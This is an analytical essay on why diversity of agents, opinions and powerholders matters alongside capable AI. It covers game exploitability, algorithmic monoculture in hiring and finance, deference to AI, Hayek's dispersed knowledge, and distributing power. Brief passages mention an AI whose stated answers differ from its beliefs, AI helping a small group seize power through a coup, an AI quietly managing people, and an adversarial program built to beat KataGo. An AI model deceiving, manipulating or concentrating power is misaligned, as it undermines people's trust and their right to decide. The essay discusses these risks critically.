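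1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation.

Developers can also check what a model produces before training on it. AlphaZero became stronger at chess by learning only from its own games, because the rules determined who had won each one. A model can also learn from its own mathematical proofs if a program rejects the invalid ones. In both cases, the check adds information that the model's output doesn't contain.

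Model collapse is therefore a good reason to preserve what people have already written and to track which text came from a model, but a weaker reason to need people to write more. Future models will need new information about the world, but cameras, laboratories and financial records can supply much of it without anyone writing an opinion.

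## Strategic value against opponents and shared failures

Diversity can be useful even when the most capable agent knows everything that everyone else knows. An opponent who can predict an agent's choices may be able to beat it, however good those choices are on average. And if everyone relies on the same system, a single fault can affect them all at once.

### Opponents who adapt

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner $1. A player who always chooses rock loses $1 a round to an opponent who always chooses paper. A strategy's exploitability is its average loss to the opponent best suited to beat it, so "always rock" has an exploitability of $1 a round. "Always paper" and "always scissors" have the same exploitability, so no fixed choice is better than the others.

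A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is less exploitable. An opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average gain of 25 cents. If the player chooses among all three at random with equal probability, no opponent can expect to gain anything, so the player's exploitability is zero.

This player needs a variety of moves but not a variety of advisers, because a single agent with a good source of random numbers can be impossible to exploit. However, random play doesn't take advantage of a predictable opponent. Against someone who always chooses rock, the random player only breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the pattern could win every round.

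In more complex games, nobody can list every strategy, so an agent has to discover what beats it. In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a vast range of strategies that beat one another in cycles. A program that trains only against its latest version can circle through these strategies without improving. If one version favours the equivalent of rock, the next learns paper, then another learns scissors, and a later one returns to rock.

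To prevent this, DeepMind (2019) trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, in a "league" of programs. It trained the main agents to beat every opponent, and others, called exploiters, only to find flaws in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could lose to most opponents and still be useful, because the main agent could learn to counter a trick that had beaten it. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, though it later proved fragile against some uncommon strategies.

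So a strong agent can benefit from weaker opponents that are good at beating it in particular. In AlphaStar's league, those opponents were programs. People contributed earlier, because AlphaStar first learned to play by imitating recorded human games.

### How much variety the strongest players need

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that variety matters most at intermediate levels of skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where players have many styles with different weaknesses, and narrow again near the best play.

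"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that strategies of intermediate skill can form very long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In Go, two players could begin by placing stones on their own halves of the board in an order that encodes a name. Once each had read the other's name, they could play to win or lose according to a list agreed in advance. The list can specify any pattern of winners, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that real players meet them.

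Czarnecki and colleagues studied more ordinary strategies by building about 1,000 players for each of several games from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They had the players compete and sorted them into groups. The first group contains the strategies that an unexploitable player would choose from at random, the second contains those it would choose from if the first group were unavailable, and so on. Rock-paper-scissors has one group of three strategies. If better players always beat worse ones, every group has one member. In games that people play for fun, such as noughts and crosses and Connect Four, the groups were largest at medium skill and shrank near the top.

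Czarnecki and colleagues got a similar result in a training experiment that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with a strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies. Populations above a certain size, which depended on the game, nearly always reached the best strategy. Stronger players have fewer styles to contend with, so they should need a smaller population to keep improving.

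The narrowing makes sense for games without chance or hidden information. A perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, even to an opponent who knows every move in advance, so doesn't need variety. In Colonel Blotto, by contrast, two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. If one player splits ten soldiers 4–3–3, an opponent can win two of the three battlefields with 5–4–1. Every fixed division loses to some other division. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the number of strategies a Blotto player had to mix kept growing with skill.

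They treat Blotto as an exception that game theorists study but few people play for enjoyment. Some real conflicts resemble it, though. A security team choosing which servers to inspect while attackers choose which to attack faces a problem more like Blotto than chess. A very capable AI would still need to vary its choices, but it could do so by itself, as one player can in rock-paper-scissors.

Later studies found the same shape in human play, with cycles most common at middling ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used a billion games between people, and *JiangJun* (2023) studied Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But the human players were all far weaker than the best programs, so the results provide little evidence about superhuman play.

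The Go program KataGo is a reason not to assume that cycles disappear at that level. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat a program trained to attack KataGo, and that program beats KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues drew most of their players from general search programs, not programs trained to defeat one particular opponent, so their samples could easily have missed a cycle like this. Such a program couldn't exploit a perfect player, but an agent can be better than every human and still be far from perfect.

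### One system for everyone

Attackers gain more from a weakness when many targets share it. Suppose it costs a criminal $1 million to find a way past a bank's fraud detector, and the method yields $200,000 from each bank that uses that detector. If ten banks each use a different detector, the criminal loses money on every one, but if they all use the same detector, a single method yields $2 million. The shared detector would have to cost more than twice as much to beat to make the crime unprofitable.

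When many decision-makers rely on the same system, the arrangement is called a monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. This can be dangerous even without an attacker. Suppose ten institutions can either build separate systems, each with an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, or share a better one with a 2% chance.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
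| Expected number of institutions that fail | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 40% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 50 |

The shared system is the better choice if ten failures at once are only ten times as bad as one. This is roughly true of systems that recommend films. It isn't true of the only ten hospitals in a region, because patients can go to another hospital when one fails but not when all ten do. Ignoring the small extra harm from a few separate systems failing together, separate systems are better if the failure of all ten is more than 25 times as bad as a single failure. If the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten at once are 100 times as bad as one, the shared system causes nearly three times as much expected harm. Hospitals have less reason to pay for separate systems if they can switch to paper records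 for a day.

The figure of 1 in 10 trillion holds only if the ten systems fail independently. A 0.5% chance of an event that disables all ten, such as a fault at a data centre they share, raises the chance that all ten fail to about 1 in 200. Buying from different companies may not prevent shared failures. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked them at random. Every firm advertised the job in the same words, and some of these applicants were probably unsuited to it, so not all of the overlap was error.

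Banks faced the same trade-off before AI. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) describes how a bank can make itself safer by spreading its investments, but many banks that spread them in the same way become more likely to fail together. Suppose two banks each hold a different investment, and each investment has an independent 5% chance of a ruinous loss. Both banks then fail 0.25% of the time. If each bank instead puts half its money into each investment, and returns follow a bell curve, its chance of failing falls to about 1%. But the banks now hold the same investments and always fail together, so the chance that both fail quadruples to about 1%.

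Each bank has a reason to make this change even if the economy would be safer without it. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that a bank doesn't account for the joint risk it creates for others. Banks may also expect a government to rescue them if they fail together. The same incentives could apply to AI. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined the dangers of relying on a few critical AI suppliers that are hard to replace. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Board has since proposed that financial institutions manage this concentration as a risk.

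### Rejections by the same algorithm

The best data on an algorithmic monoculture in use come from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the screening company pymetrics, which had applicants play online games that measured traits such as risk-taking. An algorithm then either recommended each applicant or didn't. The algorithm often differed between positions, but 42 algorithms screened applicants for more than one company.

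Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Yet every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one of the company's algorithms if they had applied for every position.

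Bommasani and colleagues did not measure how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. Ten competent, independent recruiters might also all reject someone unsuited to the work, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct. But if the games measure the wrong things, a suitable applicant who does badly at them has fewer chances to meet an employer who would notice their ability.

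*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people worry too much about this kind of exclusion. If 90 firms each have one job and 100 people apply, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one ranking or 90. The person every firm ranks second misses the first job but gets the next one. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, since there is only one to examine.

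Their reply depends on firms filling a fixed number of positions. It doesn't apply where nothing limits the number of refusals, as when several doctors use the same system and all get the result that a patient is healthy. A second opinion from another of these doctors would then be worthless to the patient.

### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm without any sudden failure. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, who makes mistakes independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if both use it. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its ranking.

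Suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. In one version of the paper's model, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If the factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The model's formulas then give the average value of a firm's hire.

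| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $124,100 | $122,700 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $128,200 | $123,900 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and each gets $123,900 on average. If both had kept their evaluators, each would have got $124,100.

The algorithm helps whichever firm hires first, raising the average value of its hire from $142,900 to $147,800. But the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is worth $100,000 on average. With separate evaluators, the second firm's hire is worth $105,400 on average, because it assesses the remaining candidates independently and may find the best one if the first firm overlooked them. The second firm therefore loses more from sharing the algorithm than the first firm gains.

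The firms' hires would have the highest combined value, $250,900, if one firm used the algorithm and the other used an evaluator. The total would be $248,300 if both used evaluators and $247,800 if both used the algorithm. But the firm with the evaluator would get $122,700 of the $250,900, so it would have a reason to switch to the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though this leaves them jointly worse off. The proof assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. These assumptions don't both hold in another standard model of ranking errors, where a firm hiring second does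 equally well with a shared ranking or an equally accurate independent one.

The loss is usually small. In the paper's example with three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another example the loss is about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible total value of hires is at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses its own source of advice. The proof assumes that no hire has a negative value and that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

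They compare the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. If candidates worth at least half of the best total have already gone to firms that hired earlier, the actual total is at least half of the best. Otherwise, candidates worth at least half of the best total are still available when the relevant firms choose. Those firms could get at least that much by switching to the source of advice they would use in the best arrangement. If none of them wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

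The harm also disappears as the algorithm improves. In the example with three candidates, both firms do better by sharing an algorithm that puts the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%. A near-perfect algorithm would almost always give the firms the two best people. So this argument is strongest for a shared system that is only slightly better than its users, and weak for one that is far better.

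A shared system can still draw on many sources of information. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms that pooled all their separate estimates into a single ensemble and shared the resulting ranking. The firms hired slightly better people than when each used its own estimate. They did worst when they all relied on one ordinary estimate, though the gap was moderate. Pooling is harder in practice, because someone still has to produce all the separate estimates. It also doesn't protect against shared failures, since a bug in the program that combines ten good forecasts affects everyone who uses the result.

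Hedden and Raghavan consider lost exploration a stronger objection to monoculture, for the same reason that transient diversity helps communities of researchers. But they point out that large platforms such as Google already show some results that look worse in order to learn more about them. A shared system can therefore explore if its owner is willing to try options that look worse.

### Deferring to a better judge

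People's beliefs can also become a monoculture if everyone adopts the opinions of the same AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended something close to this in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises his principle as saying that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs. But what an AI tells people may differ from what it believes, so they can't safely follow this principle unless they can tell whether the AI is being honest.

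Philosophers disagree about what deferring to a better judge involves. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them. This is the strong deference that Ward rejects in courts of law. One argument for it is that people who weigh their own reasons against a better judge's verdict will sometimes overrule the judge, and will usually be wrong when they do. In the example of the AI that is right 95% of the time and the person who is right 70%, the AI was right in 285 of their 320 disagreements.

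Jennifer Lackey objects in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that people who have set aside their own reasons cannot recognise when an authority has gone badly wrong. She thinks people should treat an expert as an adviser, whose opinion is important evidence but not the only evidence.

Suppose an AI recommends the wrong dose of a drug 1% of the time, and half of those mistakes exceed the maximum on the label. Only one in 1,000 of its correct recommendations exceeds that maximum, for unusual medical reasons. If a patient notices that the recommended dose is above the maximum, there is about an 83% chance that the AI has made a mistake. The patient would be far worse than the AI at choosing a dose, but would still have good reason to question this one.

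Someone who agrees with Zagzebski could reply that the label is a reason to doubt the AI's authority in this case, so the patient shouldn't defer to it. This is fair, but it requires the patient to keep using their own knowledge to judge when to defer. Zagzebski's view works better when the patient has only a vague hunch, which is a poor reason to overrule an AI with a good record, while Lackey's works better when the patient has specific evidence of a mistake.

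### When everyone defers

Deferring to an AI can be sensible for each person and still harm the group. Suppose 25 people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they can consult an AI that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. Anyone who adopts its answers will be right 25 percentage points more often, but if all 25 people do so, their majority will be right only 95% of the time.

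If three of the 25 defer to the AI, the majority's accuracy rises to about 99%, because the AI now has some influence over the vote. If nine defer, the majority is right about 96% of the time. Once 13 defer, the AI decides every vote and the majority is right only 95% of the time. The group is now less accurate than it was before anyone had the AI, even though each person who defers has become more accurate.

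Each person would do even better by adopting the majority's answer while the others kept thinking for themselves, so nobody has a reason to think independently. Similarly, the agents in Wu's simulation who copied good solutions benefited from those who explored.

The example overstates the group's accuracy, because real groups share mistakes. If all 25 people had learned the same wrong answer to one question in ten, their majority could be right at most 90% of the time, and following the AI would be better. But once they had adopted its answers, their agreement with it would no longer be evidence that it was right. Someone who didn't know they had consulted the AI might mistake 25 copies of its answer for overwhelming support.

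*What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an opinion piece on the forum LessWrong, points out that two people who disagree can each move towards the other, but someone who disagrees with a language model can hardly change it, so the person does most of the moving. If a thousand people each move 80% of the way to the same AI's estimate, the differences between them shrink to a fifth of what they were. Their average also moves 80% of the way to that estimate, including any error in it, and asking another thousand people who have done the same will not remove the error.

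People can avoid much of this loss by recording their own answer first, as Shi and colleagues suggest, and then acting on the AI's answer anyway. But they may not want to spend the extra time on an opinion they expect to discard.

### Writing and ideas become more alike

Studies of writing have found that AI can improve individuals' work while reducing the variety of what a group produces. Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers use story ideas from an AI. Evaluators rated these writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites other studies which found that AI can steer people towards opinions the model favours and away from the styles of their own culture.

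The pattern extends beyond fiction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people's argumentative essays became less varied when they wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. It also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI preserved the main content but made the writing simpler and more uniform. In a brainstorming study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), people who used ChatGPT each produced more ideas, but different people's ideas overlapped more. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that this was probably because the model proposed similar ideas to different users.

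The same paper describes a comparison using 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional essay by a person contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4. This is weaker evidence about how AI affects people, because it compares human essays with AI essays rather than comparing people who had AI help with people who didn't.

Some of the apparent similarity may come from how researchers measure it. Many studies convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate how close the lists are. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that a common version of this measure is sensitive to text length. If AI help makes everyone's essays a similar length, they could score as more alike even if their ideas were as varied as before. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that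 AI makes people's sentence structure more alike but not necessarily their meaning.

People whose prose is similar can still find one another's mistakes. Two engineers can use the same AI to polish their reports and still disagree about whether a bridge is safe. But if both asked the AI whether the bridge was safe before inspecting it, the second report might add nothing to the first. People corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes after seeing its suggestions, which is therefore more worrying than the similarity of their stories.

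## Knowledge and values that rest with people

Someone who crosses the same bridge every day may notice a new rattle that appears in no engineer's report. An AI that reasons far better than this person still won't know about the rattle unless somebody tells it or a sensor picks it up. Some economists and philosophers argue that people will always have information of this kind that AI lacks, however capable it becomes. If they are right, AI can never know everything that people know. Others make a similar claim about values, because people seem to be the authority on what they want.

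### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) made the classic version of the argument to explain why a central planner could not run an economy well. Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on what people know about their own time and place. A shipper knows which cargo ships have spare room this week, and a factory worker knows which machine is idle. Nearly everyone has some useful information of this sort that nobody else has.

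Hayek thought that sending all local knowledge to a central planner would not work, partly because statistics lump together things that differ. A table might show that a region has 500 tonnes of timber without showing that half of it is too damp to use. The facts also change quickly. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) treats these as separate difficulties, because a planner who collected everything might still react too late.

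Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn about the rest of the world through prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know about the mine.

### Facts that don't exist yet

A farmer may know that one corner of a field drains badly. No one has collected this fact, but a cheap moisture sensor could report it. Other knowledge is harder to collect because people can't put it into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses something is wrong with a borrower but can't say what gave it away. Still, the cues were in the borrower's voice and posture, and a camera might have recorded them.

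Some facts don't exist until a person chooses or reacts. In 1979 Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, although the company's surveys suggested nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what customers said they wanted would have revealed the demand, because the product helped create it.

In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), the economist James Buchanan argued that people don't bring a fixed set of preferences to a market, and don't know what they will choose until they face the choice. He concluded that even an all-knowing designer couldn't work out in advance what a market would produce, unless people have no free will.

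This conclusion is too strong. Tomorrow's weather doesn't exist yet either, and forecasters predict it fairly well. Someone who has made a friend coffee every morning for ten years can predict what the friend will ask for tomorrow, even though the friend is still free to ask for tea. Buchanan may be right that nobody could predict every choice with certainty, but a planner could do a lot with predictions that were right 95% of the time.

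Buchanan's argument also doesn't imply that people have private knowledge, because they don't know what they will choose until they choose it. An AI could find out whether people would buy a new product by putting it on sale, as Morita did. People would need to be free to buy the product or ignore it, but the AI wouldn't need their advice.

### How AI changes Hayek's argument

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. AI can turn unspoken local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more of that data.

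Their model compares a firm whose headquarters owns everything with one whose local managers own their own branches. A café manager who owns the café gains more from learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, the model favours local ownership. If AI can transfer it to headquarters, central ownership is sure to be better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

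*N* is the number of managers, and *K* is the number of branches that headquarters can track at once. *λ* is the factor by which central direction multiplies the value of extra effort, and *α* is the share of the original value that a manager could get by working alone. With 100 managers and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* must be about 12 if headquarters can track only ten branches, but only about 1.2 if it can track all 100.

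Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume in their model that AI can extract the managers' knowledge, and they work out the consequences. As early evidence for this assumption, they describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, where a computer system in the 1980s set the times for each shop to mix dough and hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest firms' share of US retailing has grown from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Large chains have grown for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the Mrs. Fields example.

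They expect some decisions to stay local, including those that depend on rare situations or unusual tastes. But a local decision-maker needn't be human. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions by itself.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also have unspoken knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. AI could pass that knowledge to a restaurant owner, who might then no longer need to belong to a chain. Goldfarb may well be right that AI could spread power instead of concentrating it. But the reply doesn't show that any knowledge must stay with people, because here too AI acquires knowledge that used to belong to them.

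Cosmos Institute makes that stronger claim. Self-driving cars have mastered driving, a skill that the philosopher Michael Polanyi thought nobody could learn from theory alone, but Cosmos Institute considers it much simpler than judging a borrower. The bank manager has a reputation to lose and has lived in the town for years. Records of the meeting would also omit whatever their designers thought unimportant.

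These are good reasons to doubt that a model trained on bank records could replace the manager, but weaker reasons to doubt that an AI could do so if it had itself dealt with the town's borrowers for years. Cosmos Institute also points out that nobody has built a system that could replace markets, and that a society that dismantled its price system might not be able to restore it. That is a strong argument against trying to replace markets, but it isn't evidence that people will always know things that AI can't find out.

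Simulations have not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares ways of organising planning, but its planners allocate known resources and have nothing to discover. Some AI developers agree with Hayek. For example, Thinking Machines argues in a *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted by DBx (2026), that gathering knowledge for one central intelligence runs into the same problem as central planning.

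### Predicting what people want

Hayek also thought that only individuals know how much their aims matter to them. This claim seems safer than the one about spare cargo space, since a sensor can't detect how much someone values a quiet evening. But companies already predict people's choices from their past behaviour, and a very capable AI might predict those choices better than the people themselves could.

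Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied a case in which users' behaviour differed from their judgment. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would, for example, reply or linger for two minutes. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

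The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left users feeling worse about those opponents. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets, but the users in this study did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

An algorithm could therefore predict perfectly which political tweets people will linger over and still be wrong about which ones they want. Twitter had built its algorithm to predict behaviour, and a system trained on the survey answers might have predicted those answers just as well, so this doesn't show that AI can't learn what people want. But someone had to ask users what they wanted before anyone could know that it differed from what they lingered over.

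People's answers aren't a perfect guide either. When Milli and colleagues built a timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most, it was less angry and hostile, but it may have shown users more of the opinions they already held. A quick rating of a tweet is also not a considered judgment.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave people more time to think by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose more reliable sources than a feed built to maximise engagement did, and were more satisfied with the result, though they also included posts the person would simply enjoy. The researchers had left out people whose behaviour already matched what they said they wanted, so the study doesn't show how common the mismatch is.

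### Prediction and the right to decide

Even a perfect prediction of someone's choice is different from the choice itself. For example, if a pollster predicted every vote correctly, people would still have to vote to elect anyone.

Doctors encounter this difference when a relative has to choose treatment for an unconscious patient. According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, there is often no medically best option, so the right treatment depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the relative's task into the factual question of what the patient would have chosen and the moral claim that the doctors should follow that choice.

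Relatives wrongly predict what a patient would want in about a third of cases, according to one review. Researchers can't check these predictions against what an unconscious patient wants, so most studies test whether relatives can predict the patient's own answers about imaginary illnesses, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes an AI that would predict an individual patient's wishes. If it did better than relatives, that would be a good reason to consult it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with people who had made treatment decisions for others. Most supported using an accurate predictor, but they wanted to decide how to use it.

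If a patient who is awake and able to decide agrees to an operation, the surgeon may operate, even if an AI was 99% sure the patient would refuse. The agreement is evidence of what the patient wants, but it also gives the surgeon permission, which no prediction can do. The patient keeps the right to decide even if the AI is better than they are at predicting which choice they will regret.

People's right to decide is a reason to leave some choices with them, but not a reason to expect their answers to be more accurate than an AI's. A patient can defer to an AI on how likely a side effect is and still decide whether the risk is worth taking. But nobody has the same right to decide alone on matters that affect everyone.

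### How many people should hold power

AI could concentrate power, for example by helping a small group carry out a coup. *The value of moral diversity*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the best outcome would come from roughly 10,000 to 1 million people sharing control of the future, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher, because its models leave out other objections to concentrated power, such as unfairness.

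The first model has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing societies. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible goals. "Easygoers", by far the largest group, want a good life in our galaxy and don't much care what happens elsewhere, so the other two groups can buy distant galaxies cheaply. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

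In Forethought's example, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With *N* powerholders, the expected value is half the chance that at least one bodhisattva or rival is present, or ½ × (1 − 0.9998*ᴺ*). The last column of the table adds "destroyers", assumed to be one person in a million, who reduce the value to zero if even one of them is present.

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value | With destroyers |
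|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

At first, each extra person adds another chance of including a bodhisattva. The value levels off at 50% because a larger group brings in rivals just as fast. Forethought is very unsure how rare bodhisattvas are, with estimates from one person in four to one in a million. Averaged over that range, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about the same value, up to about 100,000 or 1 million.

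Destroyers might start a wasteful race to seize space. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people is a destroyer, which would make the best number of powerholders about 10,000. It gives this model less weight because it doubts that one person could do so much damage alone.

The second model is about moral trade, in which people with different values make a deal that gives all of them more of what they care about. Suppose each person cares most about their own project but also cares a little about a shared cause. If a dollar spent on the cause is worth *m* dollars to each person, and all *N* people give a dollar, each gets a benefit worth *Nm* dollars. The deal is worthwhile if *N* is at least 1/*m*. People who care a thousandth as much about the cause as about their own projects therefore need a group of at least 1,000. Forethought thinks *m* could be as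 low as a millionth, so this benefit levels off at about a million people.

Someone who kept their dollar while everyone else paid would do even better, so the deal needs a government or an enforceable contract. The gains in the model also come more from the number of people than from their variety, since a thousand people with the same favourite project could simply fund it. The deal helps a diverse group cooperate, but that doesn't show that people get more of what they want in a diverse group than in a uniform one.

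The third benefit is that powerholders may think better about their values when they argue with equals. A dictator may hear only from flatterers, including AI systems. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who champions a rare value that the others would accept if they understood it.

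But champions may not be necessary. Forethought also imagines "superreflectors", who tell their AIs to build the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. One superreflector could provide all the benefit of the champions and more. Perhaps one powerholder in ten would do this, or only one in 10,000, so having more than about 10,000 powerholders would add no further benefit. This assumes that AI could argue for a value system at least as well as the sincere believers Mill wanted people to hear from.

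Forethought acknowledges that all these numbers depend heavily on guesses. People who seize power together are also likely to think alike, so ten colleagues from one AI company might bring much less variety than ten strangers. The general pattern is more believable than any particular figure. Going from one ruler to thousands matters much more than going from a million to a billion, which is why Forethought thinks it especially important to prevent coups by small groups.

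### An AI that seeks agreement

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, suggests designing a superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and "multilateral". It would take seriously the chance that it is wrong, try small steps first and wait to see how others react, and, before acting, seek approval from people and from other superintelligent AIs with different goals.

Schwitzgebel compares a superintelligent AI to a philosophy professor who could out-argue any student about Kant but still accepts that a student might be right. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees, and the AI could do the same by imagining another superintelligence. So the AI could stay humble even if no one around it were as capable.

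The main argument for this design is that some actions take only one agent, who can go ahead even if 99 others think the action would be a disaster. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of mistaking a disastrous action for a good one, and they err independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will make that mistake. Requiring a few others to agree would prevent nearly all such disasters.

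But requiring everyone's agreement would be just as bad, because it would block too many good actions. If each of the 100 had a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a good action, at least one would object, and so block it, 63% of the time. Caution also favours existing arrangements, as Schwitzgebel recognises in citing Edmund Burke, who opposed sudden changes to institutions that had proved themselves over time. This is a serious drawback for anyone who suffers under those institutions.

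Agreement is also worth little if the AI can talk people into anything. The AI Schwitzgebel describes would have to present both sides of an argument fairly and not manipulate anyone. Schwitzgebel also suggests that an AI might respect people the way a nature lover respects wild animals. A commenter, Jared Harris, objected that such an AI might protect people in ways they didn't want, or quietly manage them, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

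### Disagreement among the people who train AI

People's disagreements can also improve an AI while developers are building it. Many systems learn from labels that people attach to examples, such as whether a post is hate speech. If four people miss an insult that a fifth recognises, a majority vote labels the post harmless, and the AI learns the majority's mistake. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call this kind of loss "perspectival homogenization".

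They give four reasons why disagreement can be informative:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge, and tend to share it more fully when they don't expect everyone to agree.
- People who have thought hard about the mistreatment of a group, usually together with its members, may notice harms that others miss.
- People who disagree have to give reasons, and each side looks for evidence that the other has overlooked.
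- Disagreement is a sign that everyone should be less confident.

These reasons also apply to questions with a right answer. One evaluator might warn that someone could identify a person by combining an AI's output with a dataset that no other evaluator knows about. A majority vote would discard that warning even though it is correct.

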